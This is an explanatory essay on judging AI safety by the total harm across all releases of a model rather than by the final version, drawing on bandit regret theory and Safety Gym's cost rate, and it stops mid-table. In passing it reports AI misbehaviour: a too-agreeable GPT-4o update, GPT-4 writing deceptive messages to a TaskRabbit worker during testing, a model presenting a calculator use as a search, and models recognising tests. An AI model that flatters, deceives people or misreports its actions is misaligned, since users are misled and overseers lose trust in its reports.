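# Judging AI safety by the total harm of all releases, not by the final model

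## Two ways to score a system that keeps changing

AI products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. After launch, developers keep releasing new models, patching existing ones, undoing changes that went wrong and withdrawing some versions. People use the products throughout, and any version can harm some of them.

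That leaves two ways to judge how safe the product is. An *end-state score* measures only the safety of the latest or final version. *Cumulative harm* is the total harm from every version, from development to withdrawal. A developer that launches early and fixes its faults in public may end up with a slightly better model than one that launches late, but may also hurt more people along the way. Which of them has the better safety record depends on the score used and on a couple of assumptions that are easy to leave unstated.

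No single paper introduced this question. It draws on regret theory in online learning, which is the mathematics of losses that build up while a decision-maker is still learning, and on the argument for iterative deployment, which means releasing successive versions and using what is learned to improve the next. It also draws on models of driverless-car safety and the practice of recording AI incidents.

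### What happens to a model after launch

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes to ChatGPT by date. The most visible change is a new model. GPT-5.6 Sol began to reach paying users on July 9, 2026. *OpenAI API models*, a community-run tracker on endoflife.date, lists GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29 that year, GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26 and two GPT-6.2 models on November 17.

Companies also patch models between releases. Some patches involve retraining. In October 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of distress more accurately. Other patches don't change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by editing its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. That same month, an update accidentally reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent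 on problems at its "Extended" setting, and OpenAI restored it on February 4.

Developers sometimes return to an earlier version of a model. OpenAI reverted an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too agreeable. In June it rolled back a version of o4-mini that was less than a week old, after automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content.

A model can stay in use after it is retired. OpenAI (2026) reports that it withdrew GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, brought it back after some paying users asked for more time, and then set a second retirement date of February 13, 2026. That date applied only to ChatGPT, and other companies' software could still call the model through the API, the interface that OpenAI sells to programmers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, promises on its *Model deprecations* page to give at least 60 days' notice before a public model stops answering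 requests, but Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's platform set their own retirement dates.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that Amazon still listed Claude 3 Haiku 143 days after Anthropic had retired it. They sort changes to a product into three layers. At the model layer, the weights change. At the system layer, the developer changes the system prompt, the filters for unsafe content, the tools the model can use or the routing that decides which model answers. At the surface layer, the chatbot and the API may differ, or one model may replace another partway through a session. Most governance rules apply to the weights, but many of the changes happen in the other layers. For example, the same GPT-5 weights behave differently on Microsoft's Azure because Azure turns on a content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't have.

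A product's name doesn't reliably show which version of a model is being served. The Chinese developer DeepSeek served ten documented releases under the name deepseek-chat over nineteen months. Of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, seven publish quantitative safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to check that the version it tested is the version it now serves. So even with an end-state score, it is hard to say which version was scored.

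The boundary between one version and the next is partly a matter of choice. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, measures the size of a change by sending the same requests to both versions and calculating the share for which the type of outcome differs, such as when one version answers and the other abstains. This statistic can show that an update needs investigation, but it doesn't measure harm. A high share may mean that the update fixed something, and a low share may be falsely reassuring because the statistic doesn't count answers that got worse but are still answers.

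### The terms of the sum

For the purpose of counting harm, then, "the model" is a sequence of versions, and each version needs two numbers. Its *harm rate* is harm per unit of use, such as injuries per million miles or harmful replies per million conversations. Its *exposure* is the amount of use over which harm can occur, in users, conversations or miles. Multiply the two for each version and add up the results:

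$$H = \sum_{v=1}^{n} r_v \times E_v$$

Here $r_v$ is the harm rate of version $v$, $E_v$ is its exposure, $n$ is the number of versions and $H$ is cumulative harm. The end-state score is $r_n$ alone or, more often, a test result used as a proxy for it.

Patches mostly change the rate of harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that one update to GPT-5 cut the rate of replies falling short of the company's standards in difficult mental-health conversations by 65%. Retiring a model reduces exposure, to zero if every platform withdraws it. The total can also include harm from before launch. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) points out that testing can itself expose outsiders to a model, and mentions that testers of GPT-4 used it to write deceptive messages to a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit.

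The influential paper by Shevlane and colleagues argues for testing models before release, but its recommendations cover more than the end state. It describes deployment as a large increase in a model's exposure to the world, best done gradually, and asks developers to evaluate risky updates before launch and keep reviewing the product afterwards. However, a product can pass every one of these checks without anyone adding up any harm it caused between them.

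Test scores are also a weak substitute for harm rates. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, argue that most pre-release evaluations give little evidence of how often a model will misbehave in real use, because the test prompts cover too little, are unrepresentative, and can generally be recognised by models as tests. To estimate that rate, they take real conversations with an older model, delete its last reply, have the new model write a replacement, and count the bad replacements. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), this method's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or a little under 7. The worst errors were about ten times larger.

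That is good enough to put real numbers into the formula for common faults. But it can't be expected to detect behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and a fault at that rate would still occur 5,000 times in a billion messages. Rates also differ by type of fault. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) compared five successive OpenAI models and found failure rates spanning four orders of magnitude. One fault, in which the model used its search tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, first appeared in GPT-5.1. A single harm rate for "the model" therefore describes only one kind of harm in one version.

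Adding different kinds of harm together requires a common unit. For deliberate misuse, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) defines expected harm as the yearly number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from a success in a unit fixed beforehand. It then scales the total by type of release, counting public API access as 1, restricted access as less, and downloadable weights possibly as more, since anyone can copy the weights and strip out the safeguards.

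The same model subtracts a baseline, the harm that attackers would have done without AI. This baseline is an example of a *comparator*, the alternative against which harm is measured, which might be no release, a later release or the best possible system. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, treat a one-off claim that a model "passed" its robustness test as a warning sign. They propose tracking the gap between each successive update and a stated comparator, which is the formal idea of regret. The comparator can be either the true optimum or the best system anyone could feasibly have built, and the choice can greatly change how the same developer is judged.

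### Two invented developers

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose demand for an AI service over four quarters is 100, 200, 400 and 800 million conversations. Developer A releases immediately and improves its product every quarter. Developer B spends two quarters on further work, then launches with a harm rate of 1 per million conversations, which stays constant. All harms are equally serious.

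| Quarter | Demand (millions of conversations) | A: harms per million | A: harms | B: harms per million | B: harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 8 | 800 | not released | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | 4 | 800 | not released | 0 |
| 3 | 400 | 2 | 800 | 1 | 400 |
| 4 | 800 | 0.5 | 400 | 1 | 800 |
| Year | 1,500 | | 2,800 | | 1,200 |

A has the better end-state score because its final rate is half of B's, but B's cumulative harm is well under half of A's. Both calculations are correct. A did as much harm in its first quarter as in its third, with one-fourth as many users, and an end-state score leaves out that early harm by design.

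But B's total leaves out any harm to people who would have used B in the first two quarters, when A handled 300 million conversations. If those people went without and came to no harm, 1,200 is the right figure for B. If they instead used an older, worse product with a rate of 10 harms per million conversations, that adds 3,000 harms, which brings the total for B's policy to 4,200 and again puts A ahead. B's delay prevents more harm than it causes only if the alternative's rate is below about 5.3 per million.

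The score must also account for exposure. The table makes the generous assumption that B gets the whole market on the day it launches. If B had to build up its audience from scratch, with 100 million conversations in the third quarter and 200 million in the fourth, its own harms would fall to 300. B would then look far safer on total harm because it had so few customers. Counting the other 1,200 million conversations at the alternative's rate of 10 harms per million brings the total for B's policy to 12,300.

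So a cumulative harm total can't be interpreted until someone has fixed the exposure and the comparator. This is a weakness of the score, because both choices are open to argument and a developer will naturally prefer the ones that suit it. The example also takes A's falling harm rates as given. The argument for iterative deployment depends mainly on whether A improved *because* it released early, and whether B could have reached a rate of 1 without watching A.

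### Total, rate and forecast

Dividing total harm by total exposure gives a lifetime rate, which keeps a small product from looking safe merely because it is small. Over the year, A caused 2,800 harms in 1,500 million conversations, or about 1.9 per million, and B caused 1,200 in 1,200 million, or exactly 1 per million. The rate hides growth, though, because a product can hurt more people each year even as it becomes safer per use.

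Something like that seems to have happened with chatbots and self-harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often US users turned to chatbots for support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how often the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them. It takes the share of bad conversations from OpenAI's figures for its successive models, which were roughly 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. As in the summation formula, it applies each share to the months in which it held and adds up the results.

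Exposure was about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The share of conversations that were bad fell from 60% to 33%, but their number rose by two thirds, from about 2.4 million to 4 million. An evaluation of only the version in service in December 2025 would have found a rate of 8%, although most of that year's bad conversations came before August.

These rough numbers are based on the assumption that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT, and they count bad conversations, not injuries. With a factor of two of uncertainty on the harm figures and somewhat less on exposure, the paper's simulation gave only 59% of its weight to the pattern of rising use and falling rate. Mengesha and colleagues add that a full analysis would need net harm, after subtracting any harm the chatbots prevented by displacing something worse. This again requires a comparator, which they don't try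 to estimate here.

The total and the lifetime rate measure past harm. The *expected future total* is the expected harm rate from now on multiplied by the expected use, and past harm matters to it only as evidence. This is the number that matters to someone choosing between A and B at the end of the year. The end-state score helps estimate it, because the latest version's harm rate is a natural first guess at the next one's. Suppose use holds at 800 million conversations a quarter and neither developer changes anything. Over the second year, A causes 1,600 harms and B causes 3,200. Adding the first year, and still leaving out the people B didn't serve, brings both totals to 4,400. From then on, A has the lower total as well as the lower rate.

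The forecast assumes that A's final version will stay unchanged for another year, which is doubtful judging by ChatGPT's release notes.

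## Regret: the mathematics of adding up losses along the way

Developer A did much of its learning while the public was using its product, and developer B did its learning before the public used its product. Mathematicians have studied that choice since the 1930s using a model called the *multi-armed bandit*, after the "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. A gambler faces several machines that pay out at different, unknown rates and must decide where to put each coin. The gambler can play the machine that has paid best so far, which is called *exploitation*, or try the others to learn more about them, which is called *exploration*. Exploring wastes coins on bad machines, but a gambler who never explores may stick with the wrong machine forever.

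Thompson originally studied the bandit problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, because a doctor must choose a treatment for the next patient before anyone knows which treatment is best (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, 2012). Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook *Bandit Algorithms* (2020) still describes clinical trials as a future application, although large technology companies already use bandit algorithms to place advertisements and recommend news.

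### Cumulative and simple regret

Suppose there are $K$ options, or *arms*. Each pull of arm $i$ yields a reward between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise, and the average reward is $\mu_i$. The best arm has average $\mu^*$, and the *gap* of arm $i$ is $\Delta_i = \mu^* - \mu_i$. If the player pulls arm $I_t$ in round $t$, the *cumulative regret* after $n$ rounds is

$$R_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{I_t}\right)$$

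This sum measures the quality of the choices, not luck. A patient who happens to recover on the worse of two drugs still adds to it. Grouping the rounds by arm turns the sum into $\sum_i \Delta_i T_i(n)$, where $T_i(n)$ is the number of times the player pulled arm $i$. Like the formula for cumulative harm, this multiplies a rate by an exposure, but the rate $\Delta_i$ is relative to the best arm.

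When the rounds are over, the player recommends one arm, $J_n$, for future use. The *simple regret* is the gap of that arm alone:

$$r_n = \mu^* - \mu_{J_n}$$

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), who proposed this second measure in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, explain the difference with two medical products. In a trial for a severe disease, the test subjects are the patients who need curing, so every wrong choice counts and cumulative regret is the right score. A company developing a cosmetic cream can try several formulas on volunteers and measure how moist their skin is. Only the cream that goes on sale matters, so simple regret is the right score. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) points out that simple regret lets an algorithm explore freely, because bad choices before the last one don't count.

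The invented developers from the previous section also rank differently on simple and cumulative regret. We can compare each with a service that had A's final rate, 0.5 harms per million conversations, from the first day. A then has a simple regret of zero and a cumulative regret of 2,050 harms. B has a simple regret of 0.5 harms per million conversations and a cumulative regret of 600 harms over the conversations it handled.

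### The price of a low total

If a player keeps choosing at random, cumulative regret grows in proportion to $n$. Good algorithms reduce this to logarithmic growth, so that ten times as many rounds add only a fixed amount. A standard one is the *upper confidence bound* method, or UCB. For each arm, it adds a bonus of $\sqrt{\alpha \ln t / T_i}$ to the average reward so far, then pulls the arm with the highest sum. $\alpha$ controls how much the method explores. The bonus is large for arms with few pulls, so the method occasionally tries neglected arms again, but it pulls each bad arm only on the order of $\ln n$ times.

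Those savings come at a price. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz consider *Bernoulli* arms, where each pull either succeeds or fails. Suppose that on every Bernoulli problem an algorithm keeps its expected cumulative regret below $C\,\varepsilon(n)$, where $\varepsilon$ is some function of the number of rounds and the constant $C$ may depend on the problem. Then take any three or more Bernoulli arms whose success rates all differ and are all below 1. For some ordering of those arms, and some constant $D$, the expected simple regret satisfies

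$$\mathbb{E}\,r_n \;\geq\; \frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best arm and the second best. This holds whatever rule the player uses to make the final recommendation. The smaller the guaranteed total, the higher the floor under the error at the end.

The proof starts from a case where the best treatment, by bad luck, fails every patient who gets it during the trial. An algorithm with low cumulative regret will soon stop prescribing it, because if the treatment really were useless, prescribing it often would add a lot of regret. The best treatment is therefore tried only a few times, and a few failures in a row aren't that unlikely. At a success rate of 50%, ten straight failures happen about once in a thousand trials and twenty about once in a million.

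If the worst treatment has also failed every time, the data can't distinguish it from the best. An algorithm that favours one of them will favour the wrong one if someone swaps their labels. In at least one of the two orderings, it misses the best arm at least half the time, which is where the factor of ½ comes from. The theorem applies only to *some* ordering because an algorithm that always recommends arm 1 has no regret when arm 1 is the best.

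The conditions require a treatment that can fail, because one that never fails can't have a run of failures. They also require a third treatment so that, if the best one were useless, the algorithm would still have a better choice than the worst one.

The chance of wrongly rejecting a good treatment depends on how many pulls it gets. If an arm that looks bad gets $c \ln n$ of the $n$ pulls in a trial, the chance that a treatment with a 50% success rate fails every time is $(1/2)^{c \ln n}$, which equals $n^{-0.69c}$. This decay is polynomial, so doubling $n$ divides the chance of error by a fixed factor. A policy with logarithmic cumulative regret can't make the chance of error fall faster than polynomially. If each of the $K$ arms gets $n/K$ pulls instead, the chance is $(1/2)^{n/K}$, which falls exponentially.

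Uniform exploration achieves that exponential rate. The player pulls every arm in turn and recommends the one with the best average, and the expected simple regret is then at most $\sum_i \Delta_i e^{-\Delta_i^2 \lfloor n/K \rfloor}$, summed over the arms that aren't the best. For example, take three treatments that cure 70%, 50% and 40% of patients. A uniform trial on 300 patients loses 50 recoveries compared with giving everyone the best treatment, and the bound on its simple regret is 0.0037. Doubling the trial to 600 patients doubles the loss to 100 recoveries but lowers the bound to 0.00007, which is about 55 times smaller.

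In *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*, Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021) work out the constants in the trade-off between limiting regret and finding the best option. In their example, a drug company with 1,000 tests wants to find the best of ten candidate vaccines while protecting participants from side effects. They prove that no algorithm can do both optimally. If the best vaccine beats every rival by at least 10 percentage points, their bound implies that a method guaranteeing a cumulative regret of at most 50 must, in some case, pick the wrong vaccine at least about 0.3% of the time. Accepting a cumulative regret of 100 reduces that lower bound to about 0.003%.

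### Where the conflict is weaker than it looks

A low total doesn't lead to a terrible final choice. Suppose the player recommends each arm with a probability equal to its share of the pulls, which amounts to picking a past round at random and recommending whatever was used in it. The expected simple regret is then exactly the average regret per round:

$$\mathbb{E}\,r_n = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,R_n}{n}$$

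An algorithm with a cumulative regret of 50 after 1,000 rounds can always offer a recommendation with an expected simple regret of 0.05, its average regret per round. Low cumulative regret therefore guarantees a decent end state, but it rules out the extreme accuracy that comes from testing bad options heavily. Researchers score training runs with a similar average, the cost rate, which is the average safety cost per step.

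The theorem also concerns a fixed set of arms and a growing number of rounds. If we instead take the hardest problem for each $n$, uniform exploration and UCB perform almost equally well. Simple regret is at most of the order of $\sqrt{K \ln K / n}$ for uniform exploration and $\sqrt{\alpha K \ln n / n}$ for UCB, and no method can beat the order of $\sqrt{K/n}$. The hardest problems are those where the leading arms are so close that choosing the wrong one adds little regret. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (2025) states that there is no fundamental trade-off between the two regrets, since algorithms that are optimal for cumulative regret can match the best simple regret up to a constant factor. This result and the theorem are both correct because they address different questions.

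Bubeck and colleagues warn readers to treat their lower bound as a statement about very long experiments, even though it formally holds for any number of rounds $n$. With 20 arms and 200 rounds, uniform exploration tries each arm only ten times, whereas UCB quickly concentrates on the promising ones. In their simulations with 20 arms, the results were unclear for small $n$, but the UCB-based methods made better recommendations as $n$ grew. They never saw uniform exploration overtake these methods, because by the time it would, simple regret is usually too small for the computer to register.

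Cumulative regret is also hardest to avoid in short experiments. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) prove that it grows almost linearly at first and logarithmically only in a final phase. An algorithm's long-run guarantee therefore gives early adopters little protection.

### How long to test

Most organisations run a trial, choose a winner and stick with it, rather than using UCB. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the cumulative regret of this procedure into two terms, one for people who get the worse option during the trial and one for the risk of rolling out the wrong option afterwards. A longer trial increases the first term and reduces the second.

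Suppose 100,000 people will eventually use one of two products, and the better one succeeds 10 percentage points more often. A trial that splits 200 people evenly between them loses about 10 successes, but the standard bound allows up to a 37% chance of then choosing the wrong product, for an expected loss of up to almost 3,700 successes afterwards. With 1,500 people, the expected loss is about 75 during the trial and at most about 5 afterwards. With 10,000, the later loss is practically zero, but the trial loses 500. So a developer that wants to minimize the total loss should still test a good deal, but stop well before it has removed all doubt.

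Changing how methods are scored can also change which one wins. *Learning from Acceptance* (2026) studies a data collector who must decide how much disagreement to tolerate between reports, some of which come from an adversary. An earlier method explored for a fixed number of rounds, and its designers judged it only by the threshold it finally chose. When the paper scored all 100,000 rounds, that method had a cumulative regret of about 14,059, compared with 8,853 for a new algorithm designed to keep the total low.

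A single score can combine both goals. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) adds the error in the final estimates of all the arms to the average regret, with a weight that sets their relative importance. One can then calculate the best way to divide the tests between the arms. But the person running the experiment has to choose the weight, which for a safety record means deciding how much harm to accept today for a given amount of knowledge.

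### What carries over to AI releases

The theorem doesn't prove that a developer must hurt people now to have a safe model later.

It is unclear what counts as a round. If each release is a round, $n$ is far too small for a result about very long experiments, since DeepSeek had only ten documented releases in nineteen months. If each conversation is a round, $n$ is in the hundreds of millions and the theorem is of some use, but then it describes a live test that divides traffic between a few fixed versions, which has little bearing on whether to launch this year or next.

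The arms in a bandit problem also never improve, and pulling one reveals nothing about the others. But engineers who find a fault in one version of an AI can fix it in the next, and successive versions may share training data and filters. Developers can also learn from each other, since one can study another's failures without having any users of its own. Even in the bandit model, harm doesn't guarantee learning, because a player who pulls the same bad arm a million times accumulates a large regret and still knows nothing about the other arms.

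The theorem's most important assumption is that the player can learn about an arm only by pulling it and taking the full loss. Bubeck and colleagues developed simple regret for cases where a pull uses resources, such as computing time, but harms nobody. If a developer can find a model's faults that way, it can test extensively in private and then release the best model, which keeps total harm low and still gives a good end result.

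One efficient method for this is Sequential Halving, which Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2023) analyse in *Revisiting Simple Regret*. It tests all the candidates equally, drops the worse half and repeats until one is left. With 16 candidate models and 64,000 tests, each model gets 1,000 tests in the first stage, and the last two get 8,000 each in the final stage. Zhao and colleagues prove that a variant of the method reaches the best possible worst-case rate. A regulator would presumably also want the algorithm to certify how good its recommendation is, which simple regret doesn't require. Zhao and colleagues call it an "unverifiable" measure for this reason.

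One harmless way to test an AI model is to replay conversations, as Williams and colleagues do, so that no user sees the new model's replies. Jin and Lee recommend detailed simulations and isolated test networks. When a test requires real use, they suggest starting with a small group of users or with non-critical tasks, which still exposes people to risk, but fewer of them.

An AI product is partly like the cream and partly like the treatment for a severe disease. The comparison with the cream applies to faults that show up in private tests, and there is no excuse for discovering those on the public. But the replay method can miss very rare behaviour, and no replay shows how a person would have responded over weeks of use. Faults like these resemble the disease case because, at least until someone invents a better test, developers can find them only by letting people use the product. The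 case for early release depends heavily on how many of a product's serious faults are of this kind, which is an empirical question that regret theory can't answer.

### Jin and Lee's two loops

A bandit player knows what the arms are, but an AI developer may not know which dangers exist. Jin and Lee extend regret to cover this case. They represent the world as a *Markov decision process*, a formal model that lists the possible situations, the available actions, the chance that each action leads to each new situation, and the payoffs. The AI community works with its own *perceived* version of this model, which may leave out rare disasters or understate their severity.

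Learning then happens at two speeds. In the *slow loop*, indexed by $t = 1, \dots, T$, the community revises its picture of the world, for example after users discover a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. In the *fast loop*, indexed by $i = 1, \dots, N$, developers improve the system within the current picture. Each attempt is a policy $\pi_{t,i}$, a rule for what the system does in each situation. Its gap is

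$$\Delta(t,i) = V(\tilde\pi) - V(\pi_{t,i})$$

where $V$ is the expected total payoff in a chosen comparator world and $\tilde\pi$ is the best policy in that world. Whether that world is the real one or the best feasible model of it, it may change from one slow-loop step to the next. Jin and Lee average the gap over both loops:

$$\mathcal{R}(T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta(t,i)$$

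A system is called *antifragile* if $\mathcal{R}(T)$ falls as $T$ grows, and *fragile* if it rises. The writer Nassim Taleb coined the word "antifragile" for things that gain from shocks.

This is an average, although it resembles a cumulative safety score, so it can fall even as total harm rises. For example, if the gap shrinks from 10 to 6, 4 and then 3 harms per million conversations over four updates, but use doubles each time, the total harm from the gap rises with every update.

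| Update | Gap | Average gap so far | Sum of gaps so far | Use (millions of conversations) | Extra harms in the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 200 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.7 | 20 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 3 | 5.75 | 23 | 800 | 2,400 |

This system is antifragile by Jin and Lee's definition. Yet the sum of the gaps has risen to 23, as it must whenever the gaps are positive, and the number of people harmed per period has more than doubled. The definition gives every update the same weight, regardless of how many people use it.

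The average also reacts slowly. Gaps of 10, 2, 4 and 5 give averages of 10, 6, 5.3 and 5.25, so the system still counts as antifragile after two updates in a row have made it worse. A developer whose gap is 1 at every step has a constant average and doesn't qualify, although it does better than either of these systems at every update. Jin and Lee discuss such steady systems and argue that they seldom occur because new threats keep accumulating, but the definition still favours developers that start badly.

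Jin and Lee also want the fast loop to converge on a nearly optimal policy, but their stated condition is too weak. It requires only that the average gap be $o(N)$, meaning it becomes negligible compared with $N$ as $N$ grows. A gap that stays at 10 forever meets this condition, because $10/N$ goes to zero. A gap that grows like $\sqrt{N}$ also meets it. Convergence requires the *sum* of the gaps to be $o(N)$, so that the average goes to zero, which is probably what they meant.

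Even with the condition corrected, developers could find the best policy for the world as they perceive it and still be far from the best one for the real world. Jin and Lee prove that this shortfall stays above zero if the community misjudges its chosen policy badly enough. In that case, more work in the fast loop doesn't help, and someone has to notice that the picture of the world is wrong.

These are reasons to use $\mathcal{R}(T)$ to measure whether a developer is learning. Measuring how much harm the developer did along the way also requires at least the exposure column and a total.

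### Comparators that move and comparators that react

Jin and Lee's comparator can stand still or move, which is a standard distinction in regret theory. Jin (2024) sets out both versions in *Preparing for Black Swans*. Let $\ell_t(a_t)$ be the loss from the action taken in round $t$. *Static regret* compares the total with that of a single action $u$ repeated throughout, and *dynamic regret* compares it with a sequence of actions $u_1, \dots, u_T$:

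$$\text{static: } \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\ell_t(a_t) - \ell_t(u)\big] \qquad \text{dynamic: } \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\ell_t(a_t) - \ell_t(u_t)\big]$$

Judging a developer by static regret can lead to the opposite verdict from judging it by dynamic regret. Suppose a developer has two content filters, and attackers change their methods halfway through the year. Filter X would let through 1, 1, 9 and 9 harmful replies in the four quarters, and filter Y would let through 9, 9, 1 and 1. The developer uses X for three quarters and then switches to Y, for a total of 12. Either filter on its own would have let through 20, so the static regret is −8 and the developer looks excellent. Switching after two quarters would have let through only 4, so the dynamic regret is 8, all because the developer switched one quarter late.

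For a product under constant attack, dynamic regret is the more informative of the two measures, but it is very demanding. It depends on how far the best action moves over time, which is called the *path length*. If the best action keeps changing unpredictably, no algorithm can stop regret from growing in proportion to time. Jin's 2024 paper, an earlier attempt to define antifragility, requires regret to grow less than proportionally as the environment becomes more changeable. Jin acknowledges that known lower bounds seem to make this impossible, but replies that real changes often have patterns that worst-case proofs ignore. Jin's later test, developed with Lee, is whether the average gap falls, which doesn't show how a system responds to more change.

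Static and dynamic regret both assume that the losses would have been the same whatever the developer had done before. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) show in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that ordinary regret is misleading when the environment reacts to the player's moves. It compares the player's loss with the loss from playing something else while the environment keeps reacting to the original moves, which could never happen. Worse, an algorithm can get low regret by provoking reactions that make every alternative look equally bad.

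Their remedy is *policy regret*, which replays the whole history. If $f_t$ is the loss in round $t$ given all the actions so far, policy regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right] - \min_{(y_1,\dots,y_T)} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y_1,\dots,y_t)$$

where the $X$s are the player's actions and the minimum is over some class of alternative sequences. In the simplest case the class contains only sequences that repeat one action. A broader class allows a fixed number of switches.

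The gap between ordinary regret and policy regret is largest when a mistake can't be undone. Arora and colleagues construct an environment where the loss is 1 in every later round if the player opens with action $y$, and 0 otherwise. After a wrong opening, ordinary regret is zero because no later choice makes any difference. Policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because a different opening would have avoided all the losses. An AI developer might be in this position if its first release taught attackers a technique that worked on every later version. Each update would look as good as any alternative at the time, and ordinary regret would not reflect the harm caused by the first release.

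If losses can depend on all of the player's past actions, no bandit algorithm can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, $T$. Such a guarantee is possible if losses depend only on the last $m$ actions. The player can repeat each action for a batch of rounds longer than $m$ and learn only from the batch's average loss, so that most of each batch reflects the current action. For an ordinary bandit problem, this raises the growth of regret from about $T^{1/2}$ to about $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, regret would be 10,000 instead of 1,000, with batches of about 100 rounds.

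A developer could use the same method to learn how users and attackers adapt to a release. It would leave each version in place until they have adjusted, then judge the version on the whole period. But if the version turns out to be faulty, people are exposed to it for that whole period.

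## Measuring the damage an AI agent does while it learns

Researchers in reinforcement learning directly measure the harm done during learning, at least in simulation. *Reinforcement learning* trains an AI system, the *agent*, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy, or rule for acting, to earn more. It has to try actions before it knows what they do, so some will be dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. At first it may flail at random and hit someone working nearby. Researchers call the problem of learning without such accidents *safe exploration*.

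Most agents train in simulators, where accidents hurt nobody. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) expected some training to move into the real world because simulators reproduce human behaviour badly. They therefore wanted a safety score that covered training as well as the finished agent.

### A limit instead of a fine

The obvious way to discourage accidents is to subtract a fine from the reward, but the designer can't work out beforehand which fine will produce an acceptable number of accidents. In OpenAI's example, a self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays for each collision. If the fares are high enough, reckless driving is profitable. If the fine is too high, the agent may learn nothing.

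Ray and colleagues recommend choosing the acceptable number itself. Their framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which adds a separate cost function to the kind of formal model that Jin and Lee use. The task is then

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \leq d$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $J_r$ is its expected total reward in one attempt at the task (an *episode*), $J_c$ is its expected total cost and $d$ is the limit. *Lagrangian* methods solve this with an adjustable fine, which goes up while the agent is over the limit and comes down while it is under.

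The formula constrains one policy, but an agent goes through hundreds of policies in training. It could break the limit with all of them except the last and still solve the problem as written.

### Safety Gym and the cost rate

Safety Gym, a test suite built by Ray and colleagues, has 18 simulated environments with safety constraints. They combine three robots, three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box) and two levels of difficulty. The robots have to avoid things like danger zones, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. Each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the episode's total, whatever the robot touched. In the experiments, an episode lasted 1,000 steps and the limit on the total was 25.

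Ray and colleagues score each training run on three metrics. Two describe the policy at the end: its average reward per episode and its average cost per episode, which should be within the limit. The third is the *cost rate*,

$$\rho_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps in the whole run. Earlier researchers had already counted an agent's failures during training, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge. What they added was a standard test with this kind of count built in. They also insist that it should cover everything the agent actually did, not just its behaviour in separate tests.

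They call the choice of a rate over a total "nonobvious and potentially controversial". They defend it mainly by arguing that a lower rate means fewer unsafe events, and that a rate, unlike a total, allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. A rate is also easy to check against the limit. With 25 unsafe steps allowed per 1,000-step episode, a run that keeps to the limit on average has a cost rate of at most 0.025.

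They admit that the cost rate has two faults. The first is that early harm counts for less as a run gets longer. If an agent takes 100,000 unsafe steps in its first million and none afterwards, its cost rate is 0.1 after a million steps, four times the target, but 0.01 after ten million, although the damage is the same. The second is that a run whose costs vary widely can have the same rate as a steady one.

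The target is also lenient. Most of the Safety Gym runs lasted ten million steps, so an agent could take 250,000 unsafe steps and still meet it.

### A small reversal in the results

Ray and colleagues tested two standard algorithms that ignore costs, PPO and TRPO, and a Lagrangian version of each. They also tested constrained policy optimization (CPO), which recalculates the penalty from scratch at every update. The table averages results over the 18 environments, with three runs in each. All figures are relative to plain PPO, which scores 1. "Final violation" is the amount by which the final policy exceeds the cost limit.

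| Algorithm | Final violation | Cost rate | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.132 | 1.004 | 1.094 |
| CPO | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.784 |
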